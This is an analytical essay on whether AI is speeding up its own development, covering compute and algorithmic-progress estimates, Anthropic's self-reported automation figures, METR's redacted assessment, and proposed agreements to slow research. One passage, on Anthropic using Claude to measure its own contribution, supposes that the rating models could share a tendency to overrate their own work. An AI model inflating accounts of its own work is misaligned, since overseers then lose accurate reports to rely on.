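In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the figures that outsiders would need to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Estimates of the compute used to train leading models have been uncertain since 2024. Companies don't publish detailed research budgets or say what share of their technical advances came from AI. The economists found no data on the amount of compute that companies use to run models that help with research.

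Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data and interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

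Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions hid the methods, but METR's public conclusion that AI has helped roughly double Anthropic's pace still indicates that the approach is feasible, which could persuade other companies to spend more on the same kind of research.

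Companies also keep finished models to themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Rivals can't test these models or train on their answers, and may not have known they existed.

### What they still take from outside

Leading AI companies need more people and more chips, which other firms manufacture. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Anthropic has tripled in size in a year, while the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. Its managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently. The company therefore relies more and more on experienced people, many of whom presumably learned their skills elsewhere.

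Outsiders supply ideas too. Anthropic's models, like nearly all others, are based on Google's Transformer. To help track its own progress, Anthropic also adapted a capability index and an automation scale from Epoch AI.

AI companies' products show rivals what is possible, even when the methods behind them are secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in March 2026 four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. If one of those companies had discovered a decisive method, the others had apparently matched most of its benefit through leaks or by rediscovering it independently. However, the ranking covers only released models, and users may not notice differences on the hardest tasks.

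The model that Cunningham and colleagues use gives a rough idea of what losing recruits alone would cost. It treats the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, that leading companies' staff grows two- to threefold a year, and that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If staff grows 2.5-fold and all other spending goes on compute, then in continuous growth rates (the natural logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3):

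With hiring: (1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.10

Without hiring: 2/3 × 1.19 = 0.80

Research effort would then grow about 72% as fast as before. In a simple version of the model, progress on methods eventually slows in the same proportion, so research speed under isolation, p, would fall to about 0.7. It would not fall immediately, because the company would keep its existing staff. If chips stopped arriving as well, effort would stop growing and progress would keep slowing, unless the company's own models made up the difference. The inputs are crude, partly because the staff figures include people who do no research and the salary share may have changed.

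### Getting the same result from less compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less compute. Companies can hide it better than any other part of AI development, because a rival can buy chips but has to learn or invent better methods. Two analyses published in December 2025 give very different estimates of how fast algorithmic progress is.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability, C, to the compute used to train it, F:

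C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the model's algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

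e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The other analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI. It uses a more direct method, tracking the least training compute that any model so far had used to reach each of several scores on an index from Artificial Analysis. Between 2023 and 2025 this minimum fell about 16-fold a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels.

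| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, appendix using a direct method | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median score level | 16-fold | none given |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60-fold | none given |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

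The difference arises mainly because MIRI measured catch-up progress. The first company to reach a capability may waste compute. Its followers know that the goal is attainable, may learn some of the methods, and can train their models on answers from the leader's models. Ho and colleagues excluded such distilled models to isolate the effect of training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes them, on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. It mentions as an exception a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

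Both analyses also rest on little data. The k in the first comes from 12 Llama models. The second has between two and eight record-setting models at most score levels, and at one level the compute needed apparently fell almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The post's author accepted that tuning was an important limitation but thought the shift in compute mattered less. Leaving out two models that the critic thought might distort the result lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and did not change the median.

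The 6-fold estimate fits an isolated leader better than the 60-fold one, because a leader has nobody to catch up with. Even the 6-fold rate might not last, since Ho and colleagues measured it while companies were still learning from one another. An isolated follower would lose more. If its yearly gain fell from 16-fold to 6-fold, its progress, measured in doublings of efficiency, would slow to about 65% of the earlier rate, and a fall from 60-fold to 6-fold would slow it to 44%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the two estimates come from different methods and are very uncertain.

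Better algorithms account for about half of the progress in leading models. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, these models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and would have improved by about 0.3 from better algorithms alone, with training compute held constant. If a company's algorithmic research slowed to 70% of its former speed while its training compute kept growing, its models would still improve at about 84% of the old pace. If research speed halved, they would improve at about 73% of the old pace.

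Other evidence also suggests that losing access to chips would slow a company more than losing access to papers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past algorithmic advances, which found that the largest ones took a great deal of compute to develop and test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, published algorithms might matter less to an isolated company, and its progress would depend more on whether it could still collect or buy good data.

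### Whether AI can replace lost colleagues

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much research its own models do. It says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated with people, which means it handled large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without human involvement.

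Anthropic reported these figures itself and used Claude to produce them. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at its lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The two models could easily share a tendency to overrate their own contribution.

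AI can lead a quarter of the work without replacing a quarter of the staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. So a company with plenty of agents can still be short of people who know which result to trust or what to try next.

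In August Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The report also had a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling.

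Later estimates are mostly similar. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR included unreleased models and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

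Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the current acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

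The doubling may be partly an effect of measurement. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that grew out of work by Ho and colleagues. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. METR used a different analysis, so that error rate does not apply directly to its estimate, but it is a reason for caution.

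### Would the speed-up survive isolation?

Anthropic achieved its speed-up while it was hiring quickly and adding compute. The economists' paper is about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with human staff and compute held constant, which is closer to an isolated company's situation. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

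In the paper's basic model, progress on algorithms accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here, a is the percentage increase in the rate of new improvements when existing algorithms become 1% better. It is usually well below 1 because the easiest improvements come first. The other two terms, b and c, describe how much AI helps. When algorithms become 1% better, models become c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of new improvements by b%.

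Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They put the figure since coding agents arrived at about 9%. On these numbers, an isolated company with fixed staff and compute would gradually slow down, even with AI doing much of the work. They describe the calculation as rough and say the gain per point has been growing, so their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

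Acceleration could also stall if AI helped with only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by no more than half unless someone improves the other. The economists expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as when making existing software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. If they are right, outside researchers would be most useful for the ideas that a company's own models are worst at finding.

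A company's models may also share its mistakes. German physicists never corrected their wrong measurement of graphite because nobody outside the project could challenge it. If a company makes a mistake like that, thousands of copies of a model it trained might repeat the mistake instead of challenging it. They could still find errors by rerunning experiments, which people rarely have time to do. AI seems able to do some of the work that lost recruits would have done, but there is much less evidence that it can replace outside criticism or a rival's proof that something works.

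### What a downloaded model preserves

Chemists during the boycott after 1914 kept the journals already in their libraries. An AI laboratory cut off today could also keep any open-weight models it had downloaded. These models imperfectly retain much of the written knowledge in their training data. Staff can ask them questions that a library index couldn't answer, and can use them to explain a method, translate a foreign paper or write the code for an experiment.

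Models can also recover some of what authors leave out of their papers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. A laboratory that kept an archive of papers, code and data could therefore use a downloaded model to repeat old experiments without their authors' help.

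But a downloaded model has no information about discoveries made abroad after its training ended, and it can't look them up without a connection to the outside world. It can generate new ideas, but the laboratory must use its own compute to test them, so this counts as the laboratory's own research. A downloaded model would help a follower more than a leading company, whose own models are usually stronger.

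The boycott did the most harm to scientists who relied on the best foreign work, which suggests that this gap would matter. The gap could also grow faster in AI. If the compute needed for a given result falls 6-fold each year, a laboratory that learned nothing new for two years would need 36 times as much compute as outsiders to match them.

### Two years of research in isolation

The table below is for a project that needs two years of research with normal exchange and no separate construction. The delay formula gives the middle column. The last column shows how much more training compute the laboratory would need than outsiders after two years of isolation, if algorithmic progress outside continued at 6-fold a year and the laboratory's own slowed in proportion to p.

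| Research speed (p) | Delay | Compute needed compared with outsiders after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 months | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 6 times |

These values of p are assumptions. A p of about 0.7 is plausible for a leading company that loses papers, recruits and outside models but still receives chips, since the calculation for recruits gave a similar number. At first, while the company's staff and knowledge are up to date, p could be nearer 0.9. If the company also stopped receiving new chips, p could plausibly be 0.5 or lower.

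If AI makes research twice as fast, isolation causes a shorter delay. The same project would take one year with exchange, and a p of 0.7 would delay it by five months. But the company would still lose the same proportion of its speed, and its rivals would get further ahead in each month of delay. It would lose a smaller proportion only if AI did some of what outsiders used to do, which would raise p.

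### Restricting research by agreement

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, with verification across several companies and countries. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and asked the industry to support a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

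In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement that would go further than stopping exchange between laboratories. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

Limits on compute might not be enough, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Suppose an agreement capped training at a hundredth of the compute that today's best model required. If research continued and the compute needed fell 6-fold a year, developers could match that model within the cap after about two years and seven months, or after about a year and a half at MIRI's 20-fold rate. An agreement that also slowed research would delay them for longer.

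Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors can count chips and visit large data centres, but a small group can develop an idea without outsiders noticing much. Szilard could not persuade a few friendly laboratories to withhold papers in 1939, and an agreement on AI would have to bind competing companies and governments. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff for almost two decades. Inspectors could probably detect a secret AI project of that size more easily if it needed a large data centre, but that advantage shrinks as the compute needed falls.

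A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. This research often requires capable models, and the same finding may help developers both control a model and improve it. Regulators could exempt safety research, but they would have to decide which projects qualified. Companies might label ordinary development as safety work. Outside researchers already see little of the companies' evidence, and they might avoid projects that might not qualify.

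If an agreement restricted publication but let companies continue their research, each company would have to rediscover the others' results. Wiener thought that secrecy between American military projects had wasted at least six months on a single equation. AI companies working in secret could waste compute repeating one another's failed experiments, and might repeat accidents that shared information would have prevented. The duplication would also slow them down, which is the purpose of the agreement.

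The same effect would hinder anyone who broke a ban on research. A secret project could not openly recruit, publish or ask outsiders for advice, so even if inspectors missed it, it would probably advance more slowly than research does now. An agreement might therefore gain time even if enforcement were imperfect. How much time depends on how many of the banned methods the project already had, and on whether its own models could do the work of the people it could not hire.

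Governments could also leave research legal, restrict only the details most likely to speed up rivals, and give independent evaluators access to those details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an early, voluntary example. It preserved some outside criticism without publishing the methods, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.
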